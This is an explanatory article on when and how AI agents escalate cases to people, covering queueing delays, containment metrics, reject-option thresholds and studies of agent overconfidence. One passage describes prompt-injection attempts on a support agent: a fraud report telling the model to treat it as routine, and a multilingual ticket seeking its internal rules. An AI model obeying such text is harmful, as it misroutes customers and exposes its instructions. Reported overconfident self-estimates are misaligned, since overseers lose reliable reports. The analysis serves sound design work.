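# When AI agents hand work to people: timing, fallback paths and why users bypass agents

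## How a case passes from an AI agent to a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using software tools or talking to people, without a person approving each step. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, repair software and process office work. Sometimes an agent cannot continue with a case because a record is missing, two policies conflict, or the next step needs a permission that only an employee has. The case then needs a handoff, which means the agent transfers it to a person who becomes responsible for it.

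No common standard governs how an AI agent passes a case to a person. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent systems, treats the request for human help as a recurring pattern, but none of the systems it examined specified a general protocol for recruiting people, ranking their tasks and checking their work across institutions. Organisations mostly build their own route, which can matter more to a stuck customer than the quality of the agent.

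### A refund above the agent's limit

Suppose an online shop sells a dishwasher for $640 and it arrives with a cracked door. The customer opens a chat and asks for her money back. The shop's AI agent can look up orders, book couriers and pay refunds of up to $200, but larger refunds need a clerk.

The agent submits the refund, and the payment tool rejects it. The request is clear, but the agent lacks the authority to grant it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for people and agents who share work, labels this obstacle "authority boundary" and has separate labels for insufficient evidence and conflicting policy. The distinction is useful because another search may turn up missing evidence but won't raise a spending limit.

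A trigger is the condition or person that sets off a request for help. It could be the agent's own reading of the rejection, a monitoring program, a supervisor, or the customer typing that she wants a human. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposed a second program that watches the agent and steps in when the agent repeats the same tool call (three times, for instance), or when the task looks too complex or runs unusually long. The repetition rule could miss the dishwasher case, because after a single rejection the agent might ask for photographs, offer $200, then offer a voucher, and each step would look like ordinary service.

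*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a purely technical monitor can miss most problems, though the sample is small. Of 107 sessions, 55 were flagged as problems by at least one check, but the check on the agent's execution flagged only 6, so that check alone would have missed 89% of them. The users' messages were a better clue. After a failed turn, the next message repeated the request about half the time, compared with roughly one time in eight after a successful turn.

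Once a trigger fires, the workflow sends an escalation, the request or decision that starts a handoff. An escalation can sit unanswered for hours, during which no handoff has happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as a suspended state in which the agent stops, the request goes to a higher authority, and work resumes only when that authority responds. In CHAP's example of a shift change between two employees, the receiving person has to accept before the system reassigns the tasks. If the refund handoff also requires acceptance, then between sending and acceptance the agent has stopped and no person has taken charge.

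The case spends that gap in a queue. What happens to it there depends on the fallback path, which is what the workflow does with a case the agent cannot finish, including when no person answers. Under the five-plane definition, the agent just waits. CHAP also describes a lighter kind of question to a person, with a default answer that takes effect after a set time. Some fallback paths drop the case. The US Social Security Administration cancels any telephone callbacks its staff have not made by the end of the day and does not carry them over, according to its inspector general's report *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

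Eventually a clerk accepts the case and has to work out what it is about. A good handoff report helps by stating the obstacle, the work already done, the help needed and the point at which work can resume. For the dishwasher, three lines are enough to explain that the door arrived cracked, the photographs confirm it, and the agent needs approval for $640 before it can book a courier. The clerk approves the refund, then either closes the case herself or returns it to the agent, which books the collection.

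### Where the time goes

The delay that matters to the customer runs from the payment tool's rejection until a clerk is ready to decide. It includes the time to notice the obstacle, the time in the queue, and the time the clerk needs to understand the case.

Suppose an agent spends 12 minutes asking for photographs and offering partial refunds and vouchers before the customer demands a person. She then waits 55 minutes for a clerk, who takes 3 minutes to read the case, for a total of 70 minutes. In the first 12 minutes, the agent sent eight replies and took three seconds over each, or 24 seconds in all. The customer spent the rest of that time reading, typing and taking photographs. An agent twice as fast would therefore shorten the 70 minutes by 12 seconds.

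The 55 minutes come from a standard formula in queueing theory. A clerk who takes 5 minutes per case on average (3 to read, 2 to act) can handle μ = 12 cases an hour. Suppose escalations arrive at random at an average rate of λ = 11 an hour. If handling times vary widely around their average, the mean wait is λ / (μ(μ − λ)) = 11/12 of an hour, or 55 minutes. At nine escalations an hour, the mean wait would be only 15 minutes.

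A fast agent can make handoffs slower. If the shop uses the agent's speed to accept more chats, and escalations rise from nine to eleven an hour with no extra clerk, that 22% increase nearly quadruples the wait.

| Change to the workflow | Notice (min) | Queue (min) | Understand (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 55 | 3 | 70 |
| Agent replies twice as fast | 11.8 | 55 | 3 | 69.8 |
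| Agent checks its refund limit early | 1 | 55 | 3 | 59 |
| Nine escalations an hour, not eleven | 12 | 15 | 3 | 30 |
| Every case arrives with a clear handoff report | 12 | 3.7 | 1 | 16.7 |

In the last row, a report cuts the clerk's reading time from three minutes to one. This saves the customer two minutes directly and also cuts the clerk's handling time from five minutes to three. She can then handle 20 cases an hour instead of 12, and the wait in the queue falls from 55 minutes to less than four. The formula assumes that customers wait as long as it takes. In practice, some leave, which shortens the queue for everyone else but leaves their own problems unsolved.

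Published waiting times may omit most of the time people spend waiting. In fiscal year 2025, callers to Social Security's national number waited an average of 15 minutes by the agency's headline measure, but those who took a callback waited an average of 108.6 minutes for it. Both figures are correct because, as SSA OIG explains, the headline measure counts a caller who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Employees handled roughly 33 million calls, of which 23.8 million were callbacks. About 25 million more calls ended without service, and neither average includes those waits.

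### The person who receives the case

Three minutes is also an optimistic estimate of the time needed to understand a case, for a reason that predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and aircraft cockpits, where machines did the routine control and a human operator stood by for trouble. She argued that designers who distrusted operators automated whatever they could and left operators the hard tasks that remained. Operators also lost the daily practice that had made them good at those tasks, and they had to take over when something had already gone wrong.

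Bainbridge distinguished skill from knowledge of the present situation, which takes even a skilled person time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over in a hurry decides on minimal information. The first automated plants also relied on people who had once run them by hand, and she worried that later recruits would lack that experience.

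Bainbridge's account applies partly to the refund clerk. If the agent settles every claim under $200, the clerk sees only large and disputed ones, and a new clerk never learns on easy cases. But a chat can wait while the clerk reads, and Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can leave for several minutes from failures that unfold in seconds. She based her argument on earlier studies and plant experience, without running an experiment, so it gives a reason to expect slow or clumsy takeovers but no estimate of how slow or clumsy they would be.

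She also mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call such neglect or underuse of automation disuse. They call overreliance on automation misuse, which leads people to monitor it badly or accept poor decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

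Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms and to designers who forget how rare the events they want to detect are. Suppose 20 chats in 1,000 contain a fault that needs a person. A monitor catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which makes 49 false alerts. Because faults are rare, almost three in four of the 67 alerts that reach the clerks are false, even though the monitor classifies about 95% of chats correctly. Clerks who open enough false alerts will start to ignore all alerts, including the 18 correct ones.

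People who act on their distrust often bypass the agent, which means they get the work done, or reach a person, without going through the agent as intended. The customer might phone the shop, or type "human" before she has mentioned the dishwasher. Staff also bypass agents, as the night shift at that plant did, and studies of workarounds describe many such habits.

### What containment and retrial count

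Firms commonly judge an AI service agent by its containment rate, the share of cases that end without reaching a person. This rate does not measure whether anybody solved the problem. If a customer is offered a voucher and closes the chat in disgust, the firm still records her case as contained.

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 chats. Its AI agent resolves 550, clerks receive 250, and 200 customers give up. Containment, the share of chats that never reach a person, is 75%. If the shop hides the button that calls a person, and 100 of the 250 customers who would have reached a clerk give up instead, containment rises to 85% even though the agent resolves no more cases.

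Even Decagon, which sells AI agents, warns in *What is chatbot containment rate* that a loose definition of containment includes frustrated customers who abandoned the chat. It recommends reclassifying a session as unresolved if the customer returns with the same issue within 24 hours. A book chapter from the publisher Manning distinguishes transfers planned under a business rule from unplanned escalations and counts the planned ones as successes. Under that scheme, promptly handing off the $640 refund is a success, though containment would count it as a failure.

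A second measure is the retrial rate, which counts how often customers make contact again about the same issue. Analysts read a retrial as a sign that the first contact did not settle the issue. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, used a seven-day window on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao and found a retrial after 43% of chats, most of which human workers had handled from the start. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent is bad. The rate also depends on the length of the window. A customer who comes back on the third day counts as a retrial under the seven-day window but as a contained success under a 24-hour rule.

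Counting retrials also misses callers who give up for good. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which builds a simulated call centre from old bank records, distinguishes three events: a caller hangs up before getting an answer, a caller who hung up tries again, and a caller who got an answer makes contact again. The first two suggest a problem with access and the third a problem with the answer, but a single repeat-contact figure would combine the second and third.

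Many organisations do not collect enough data to tell these apart. The US tax agency, the IRS, runs a chatbot with scripted answers (no generative AI) that can pass taxpayers to a live employee. Its inspector general, TIGTA, reported in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) that 136,838 chats in 2023 and 2024 ended before the taxpayer reached an employee, and that the IRS left these chats out of its performance analysis. For chats that reached an employee, the IRS used a single code, "resolved or deflected", both for taxpayers who got an answer and for those the employee referred to another IRS function. TIGTA found the underlying data unreliable, so the exact count is uncertain, but more reliable data would not separate the two outcomes because the code was designed to cover both.

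Surveys can have the same gap. At Social Security, 87% of callers who answered a post-call survey question said their first contact had resolved their issue, but callers who dealt only with automation never got the survey. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service asks the IRS to measure whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, not just whether the taxpayer managed to communicate with a person or a bot.

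### Who decides that a case leaves the agent

The agent, an outside rule or supervisor, or the user could decide to hand over the case. The agent is the first to receive the payment tool's rejection. The shop could instead set a rule that sends every refund above $200 straight to a clerk, or have a program or an employee watch the chats. A customer who will not accept a voucher knows this well before any monitor could infer it. Workflows can combine these options, as Taobao's did when it let both an algorithm and human supervisors start a takeover.

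People who favor different ways of deciding when to escalate disagree about who can tell earliest that a case is stuck, and whether an agent that has just failed can judge its own failure. They also disagree about the burden of needless escalations, each of which takes five minutes of a clerk's time and lengthens the wait for everybody behind it. The customer who asks for a person bears almost none of that burden, while a shop that rewards high containment has an incentive to keep her talking to the agent. Rules can trigger requests for human approval too often, or after the decision that mattered, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out. Better detection of stuck cases would not settle whether a customer should be able to leave an agent that could have solved her problem simply because she would rather deal with a person.

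## The view that the agent should decide when to ask for help

People who want the agent to decide when to escalate argue that it learns about problems first. When the payment tool rejects the $640 refund, the agent gets the error message at once. The customer sees only a request for more photographs, and a supervisor might read the chat an hour later. The agent also has a record of everything it has tried, while a manager who writes an escalation rule has to guess months ahead which obstacles will come up.

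Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* takes roughly this view. Agents run into questions their plans didn't cover. They can look up the answers to some, but others concern preferences or intent and only the user can settle them. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. These rates don't show whether Claude asks about the right things.

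### Why asking about everything fails

A cautious designer could avoid the problem by making the agent ask before every step that might do harm. Coding agents, which write and run software, have often worked this way, showing the user a command and waiting for approval.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% proves little by itself, since most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic got stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. The vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

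Anthropic published these figures to justify removing the prompts. The testers also had no files of their own at stake, so developers at work may do better. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers describe approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The decline fits that description, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on.

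*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

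Users who stop reading prompts may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have shifted their attention from single commands to how the work as a whole is going.

All this is good evidence against routine approvals, but weaker evidence for letting the agent choose when to ask. Anthropic replaced the prompts with a separate classifier, which checks each action and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. If human attention is scarce, someone or something has to decide when to use it, but that need not be the agent. The case for the agent also requires a way to work out when a question is worth a person's time.

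### Chow's reject option

The simplest rule for when to ask for help comes from pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into classes. In 1957, C.-K. Chow worked out that such a machine should decline to answer, or "reject", when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejecting, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) recounts. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, so the machine should answer only when one class has a probability above 0.8.

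The same rule applies to a refund. Suppose a customer reports that a $60 kettle arrived broken, and the photograph is blurred. The amount is within the agent's limit, so it can decide the claim itself. A wrong decision costs the shop $50 on average, in wrong payouts or lost customers. Passing the claim to a clerk costs $4, counting her time and the customer's wait. If the agent decides correctly with probability p, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × $50, which exceeds $4 when p is below 0.92.

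The expected error costs $2.50 at p = 0.95, so the agent should decide, and $7.50 at p = 0.85, so it should ask. If the clerks are busy and a handoff costs $10 because the customer will wait longer, the threshold drops to 0.80 and the claim at 0.85 stays with the agent. Chow's rule accounts for the clerks' scarce attention by including it in the cost of a handoff.

But the rule treats p as fixed. A stuck agent can usually try something else first, and each failed attempt is evidence about whether the next one will work. It may also have other parts of the task to work on while it waits for a reply.

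### Searching, working or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a model that includes these options. Its running example is an agent that buys supplies for a manager and does not know the longest delivery time she will accept. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or she may be the only one who knows it.

In each period, the agent can search the records, do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. It can also submit its question to the manager, but only once. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question per period. The agent can keep searching while its question is pending, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

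| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the records contain the answer at all | 0.6 |
| α | Chance that one search finds the answer, if it is there | 0.5 |
| k | Number of searches that have failed so far | 0, 1, 2, … |
| q(k) | Chance that the next search succeeds after k failures | See below |
| a | Chance that the person is available in a given period | 0.5 |
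| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished | 1 |
| c | Cost of one search | 0.1 |
| η | Cost of the person's time to answer | 1 |
| κ | Submission fee: the cost of interrupting the person with a question | Varies |

After each failed search, the agent should think it less likely that the records hold the answer. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next search succeeds:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

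The numerator is the probability that the answer is in the records, the first k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, whether or not the answer is in the records.

Take an agent that has finished its other work and has a question pending, in a period when the manager is away. It can search or do nothing. Searching is strictly better when

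q(k)(η + w/a) > c

The right side is the loss from making a search. The left side includes the manager's time, η, and the wait for her, both of which a successful search saves. She is available with probability a in each period, so the wait averages 1/a periods, with a loss of w in each. In the example, η + w/a = 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so the agent should search as long as 3 × q(k) is above 0.1.

| Failed searches (k) | q(k) | 3 × q(k) | Search again? |
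|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.900 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.643 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.409 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.237 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.129 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.067 | No |

The agent gives up after five failures. This limit doesn't depend on the submission fee, which the agent has already incurred by the time the question is pending.

The fee does affect when the agent should ask. Leaving the fee aside, asking at once costs 2.48 on average in this example. Searching once, and asking only if the search fails, costs 2.96 because the question goes out a period later. But the early search has a 30% chance of making the question unnecessary and saving the fee, so it is worthwhile only if 0.3κ is more than the difference of 0.48, which means a fee above about 1.6. With a fee of 1.5 or less, the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits. At a fee of 3 it asks after one failed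 search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60 it searches beyond the point where an agent with a pending question would stop, because a successful search could still save the large fee.

### Why a good agent may ask more often

One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to put off its question, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang, Liu and Wang show that the opposite can hold. Suppose a single search settles whether the records contain the answer (α = 1), the chance that they do is 0.5, the submission fee is 1, and the other values stay the same. Their formulas then give these average costs:

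| Situation | Search first | Ask at once | Chance that the manager answers under the cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 | 50% |
| One unit of work left | 3.60 | 3.55 | 75% |
| One unit of work left, question can't be withdrawn | 3.60 | 4.00 | 50% |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it should check the records before asking the manager. If it still has one unit of work left, such as adding shipping to each supplier's price, it should ask straight away, because searching the records would delay that work. If the manager is available, she answers while the agent does the sums, and the purchase is finished within one period.

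The bottom row shows the effect of letting the agent withdraw a question. If asking means giving up the search, as in some agent software, the agent searches first. If it can withdraw the question, it asks early and searches only if the manager is away. Compared with the best plan without withdrawal, faster completion cuts the total cost by 0.75 and fewer searches cut it by 0.05, while higher submission fees add 0.50 and higher answering costs add 0.25. The total is 0.05 lower, and the manager answers 50% more questions.

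That saving is about 1%, and it depends on the submission fee, which is the firm's price for an interruption. If the fee were above 1.1, the agent should search first. A firm that undervalues its employees' attention would therefore get agents that interrupt them too much, while its accounts show a saving. The general pattern is more robust than this example. When the agent can search repeatedly, withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting that Wang, Liu and Wang tried, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average. In 19% to 40% of settings, it also raised the number of questions people answered. One more unit of work raised the number of answered questions in at least 88% of settings.

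These results are evidence against judging an agent by how rarely it involves a person, as firms do when they track containment. An agent that asks for help more often may cost less, even counting the employee's time.

### Several agents sharing one person

One person often supervises several agents at once. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes opening three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to. A question from one agent then delays the other agents.

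An obvious remedy is to give every waiting question a score, based on its urgency and on how likely the agent is to find the answer alone, and have the person take the highest score first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score computed task by task can always be right. Their counterexample has three purchases:

- A is urgent (each period of delay costs 4), and the records hold the answer with probability 0.75.
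- B is less urgent (delay costs 1), and its answer is in the records with probability 0.1.
- C is the least urgent (delay costs 0.5), and only the manager can answer it.

The manager is always available but takes one question per period. One search settles whether the records have the answer and costs 0.01. Asking and answering a question together cost 0.1.

| Who gets the first answer | Cost with A and B | Cost with A, B and C |
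|---|---|---|
| A, while B searches | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| B, while A searches | 6.135 | 7.360 |

In the top left figure, the first period of delay costs 4 + 1 = 5, and A's question and B's search add 0.11. B's search fails with probability 0.9, and B then needs an answer that costs another 1.1, which adds 0.99 on average.

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first, but when C joins, she should answer B first. If she starts with A, B's search will probably fail, and both B and C will be waiting for her. If she starts with B, A's search will probably succeed, which leaves her free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, yet a score would have to rank A above B in one case and B above A in the other.

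Such reversals are rare, so a sensible score would work well most of the time. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, the third task changed which of the other two should come first in 2% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%.

Wang, Liu and Wang's own method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, accounts for the other tasks without solving the whole problem, which grows exponentially with the number of tasks. It computes the penalty for each task if it had a person to itself, and for each pair if the two shared one, to find how much sharing adds. Suppose two agents can only wait for the manager, she is available half the time, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, so sharing adds 2. In each period, the policy picks the plan with the lowest expected total of individual penalties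 and those added by sharing.

On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum, and the worst case was 1.87% above. The policy cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Most of that advantage comes from weighing each task properly, not from coordinating tasks. A simpler policy that ignored how tasks delay each other was only 1.24% above the optimum on average. Coordination matters more as the queue grows, and with 48 tasks it saved 12% relative to the simpler policy. An agent with better timing still needs a fallback path for when people are overloaded.

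The researchers also ran the policies with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks. The agents extracted quotes, computed costs and read documents without error. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average, but there were only ten sets of tasks and the result varied widely among them. A central program decided when to ask for help, for all the agents at once. The study is therefore evidence that good timing helps, but it does not test whether an agent would get the timing right by itself.

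### Do the assumptions hold?

Wang, Liu and Wang's policy requires the chance that the records contain the answer, the chance that a search finds it, and how often the person is available. When the researchers gave it wrong values, such as half the true chance that the records contain the answer, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, although the cost for one set of tasks was 10% above. A firm can estimate these figures from its logs by counting how often past searches turned up a missing specification. Chow's rule is more demanding because it requires the probability that the agent is right about the particular case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when those probabilities contain errors.

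Agents' estimates of their own success can be far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models of late 2025 on 100 software repairs. They asked a second copy of each model to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but the second copy predicted 77% after reviewing the finished work. Suppose the refund agent is that overconfident, a handoff costs $15 and an error costs $50, so the agent hands off claims it rates below 70%. It would keep a claim it rates at 77%, expecting errors to cost $11.50, when the true expected cost is $39.

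A firm could correct for this using past results, and for one model a standard statistical correction nearly eliminated the average error. But the correction can't help the model tell good attempts from bad ones. Scores for this ability after the attempt ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With scores that low, the corrected estimates would all be close to the average success rate, so the agent would ask for help with nearly every case or nearly none.

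The estimates made during the attempt are the most direct test of the argument that the agent sees its own failures. Two of the three models usually lost confidence as they worked, but by about the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Estimates made before the work began were, if anything, slightly better than those made afterwards. However, the copies could not run tests, so they had to judge code by reading it. A payment tool that returns "limit exceeded" gives a much clearer signal. The agent's inside view of the task is most useful when the obstacle is that explicit, but a simple rule could also catch those cases.

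Wang, Liu and Wang assume that the person's replies and everything the agent finds are correct. They acknowledge that a record may be out of date and that real agents can proceed on a guess and redo the work later. Allowing for mistaken helpers is simple in principle. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies agents that escalate to a stronger AI model, derives a version of Chow's threshold that subtracts the helper's error rate. If the agent has no further work to pay for, it should ask when its chance of being right is below the helper's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. In the kettle example, the threshold is 1 − 4/50 = 0.92 if the clerk is always right and 0.9 − 4/50 = 0.82 if the clerk is right 90% of the time.

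Frequent questions may also make the clerk less reliable, as they seem to have done with Anthropic's testers. Wang, Liu and Wang count the person's time against each question, but they assume the answers stay equally good however many questions the agent asks. If each question makes later answers worse, the best policy would have the agent ask fewer questions than theirs does.

The purchasing agent knows from the start that it is missing a delivery time. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could discover for themselves what was missing. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question addressed a real gap. With all the information supplied, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three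 attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

The drop overstates how many gaps the models missed, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that resolved 80% of gaps would resolve all of them in only 41% of tasks with four gaps. The models fell short of 80%. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%.

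Two further results support letting the agent decide. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the task description, without letting it explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps appeared only during the work, so a person who read the request beforehand would probably have missed many of them too. Reinforcement learning also improved a smaller model's questions and success rate, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other. Poor judgment about when to ask is therefore at least partly a matter of training, though whether agents stop once they are stuck is a separate question.

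An agent that can estimate its chances of success well still has to act on that estimate. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer, none for declining, and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure if the penalty is 10 points, and at least 99% sure if the penalty is 100. The models almost never declined, however high the penalty. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

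Wang, Zhou and colleagues then enforced the rule themselves, declining for the model whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. All ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Enforcing the threshold made the models' answers consistent with their stated confidence, but that confidence was still too high.

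*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several studies with more favorable results, in which models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, though they still departed from the best policy. Models chose better when researchers presented the decision whether to answer on its own or split it into steps. But wording could matter more than the stakes, and in one study an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty.

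For now, a firm might do better to have the agent report its estimate and let ordinary software compare it with the threshold. The firm would still rely on what the agent sees during the work, but the decision would follow a rule outside the agent, and managers would have to set the costs used in that rule.

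## The view that rules, supervisors or users should decide

Some engineers would not let the language model decide when to escalate. They would write the conditions for a handoff into ordinary software and have supervisors watch for cases the software misses. Some lawmakers would let customers switch from the agent to a person at any time and for any reason.

### A rule outside the model

A freeCodeCamp tutorial by a developer who works with financial software describes a support agent built in 24 hours for a competition, where it placed ninth out of 1,349 entrants. The agent answered tickets about three companies' products, including Visa cards. Before the model drafts any reply, a short Python function decides which tickets go to a person, and the same inputs always produce the same decision.

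The developer doesn't trust the model with this decision, partly because customers can influence its choice. Someone could report a fraud and add a line telling the model to treat the ticket as routine. The model might also route the same ticket differently after its provider updates it. And a model that both decides and answers tends towards answering, especially on borderline tickets.

The function checks its conditions in a fixed order. It escalates to a person any spam, risky requests outside the documentation, anything on a list of sensitive matters (such as stolen cards, suspected fraud and requests to delete data), and text that looks like an attempt to manipulate the model. A harmless off-topic question, such as one about the weather, gets a standard refusal. For the remaining tickets, the function checks how closely the best passage in the documentation matches the question, and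 escalates the ticket if the match is poor.

A manager can read the whole function in a few minutes and see what will happen to a stolen card. The developer wrote fifteen tests, at least one for every branch, and the program logs the reason for each escalation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* extends this kind of record to the people involved. In its refund example, a proposed credit above one limit needs a reviewer. The reviewer raises the amount above a second limit, so another reviewer has to agree. Weeks later, an auditor can replay each step and see who changed what and why. The protocol also records escalations and timeouts differently, so the auditor can tell whether an agent escalated the case or stopped responding.

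This is a strong argument for rules, but the function is only as predictable as its inputs. An earlier step, which appears to use a language model, labels each ticket as risky, sensitive or off-topic. A customer can't argue with the Python function but can try to trick the earlier step into applying the wrong label. One competition ticket, written in French and Spanish, contained a hidden instruction to reveal the agent's internal rules, and the developer's filters for such instructions covered only English.

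### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retry limit | An agent that keeps attempting a step that fails | An agent that tries a different useless step each time |
| Time limit | A case that has stalled, whatever the reason | A quick wrong answer |
| Loop detection | Repeated actions or replies | The same reply in new words |
| Confidence threshold | Cases with a low score | Confident mistakes |
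| Detected frustration | Angry or repeated messages | Customers who give up politely |
| Case types that always go to a person | Known cases where a mistake does serious harm | Cases that the software puts in the wrong category |
| A supervisor stepping in | Problems that nobody wrote a rule for | Chats that the supervisor isn't watching |

Retry limits are easy to write, but the right number is hard to choose because it depends on how likely the agent is to find the answer. In Wang, Liu and Wang's purchasing example, the formula has the agent stop after five failed searches if there is a 60% chance that the records hold the answer, and after two if the chance is 20%. One limit for every kind of case will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

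Whether a time limit fires depends on whose time the program counts. The agent in the dishwasher case spent 24 seconds of the 12-minute chat writing replies, so a limit on its working time would probably not have fired. A ten-minute limit on the whole chat would have fired, but it would also fire while another customer was upstairs looking for her receipt.

Frustration is hard to detect because satisfied customers repeat themselves too. Suppose one turn in ten fails and customers repeat themselves at the rates in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*. Out of 1,000 turns, 50 repeats would follow the 100 failures and about 113 would follow the 900 successes, so a program that escalated at every repeat would be wrong about seven times in ten. Waiting for a second repeat would remove many of the false alarms, but customers who are stuck would have to go through another useless exchange.

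A list of case types that always go to a person works well for the stolen card, where a wrong answer delays the customer when minutes matter. But the list can also send people too much. Some of the competition's sample tickets contained several requests, and one sensitive request sent the whole ticket to a person even when the other four were routine. The developer suggests splitting such tickets, answering the routine parts and escalating only the rest.

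Supervisors can notice trouble that no rule describes, but only when they are looking at the chat. If one supervisor watches 40 chats and checks each for 15 seconds, a round takes ten minutes, and a customer who gets stuck waits five minutes on average before the supervisor sees her chat. With 200 chats, a round takes 50 minutes, and many customers will leave before the supervisor reaches them.

### How far to trust a confidence score

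A confidence score is well calibrated if the agent is right in about 90% of the cases it rates at 0.9, and so on for other scores. Putting the threshold in separate software doesn't correct the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, because the software will reliably apply the rule to scores that are too high.

The developer's score measures how well a passage matches the question and isn't a probability, so an out-of-date phone number for lost cards could score very high. The developer set the lowest acceptable match at 0.30 because of a gap in a plot of ten sample tickets, and admits that with fifty tickets it might have been 0.42. Accuracy was the weakest of the four areas that the competition judged.

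Ten cases are too few. An agent that gets a quarter of its cases wrong will still get ten out of ten right about once in 18 tries. The agent should decide on the blurred kettle photographs only if it is right at least 92% of the time. To rule out a lower rate with 95% confidence, a shop would need about 36 test cases without a mistake. A clerk could do that in an afternoon, though the shop would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

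### When the firm moves the threshold

A second objection is that the firm controls the threshold and can move it when clerks are scarce. Better calibration would not settle this objection. Chow's rule recommends moving the threshold in that situation, because a long queue raises the penalty for each handoff.

Suppose the shop receives 100 kettle claims a day and, across those claims, the agent's chance of deciding correctly is spread evenly between 0.80 and 1. A wrong decision costs the shop $50, as before.

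| Cost of a handoff | Agent decides if its chance of being right is at least | Claims that go to a clerk | Agent's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 (quiet day) | 0.92 | 60 | 1.6 |
| $7 | 0.86 | 30 | 4.9 |
| $10 (busy day) | 0.80 | 0 | 10 |

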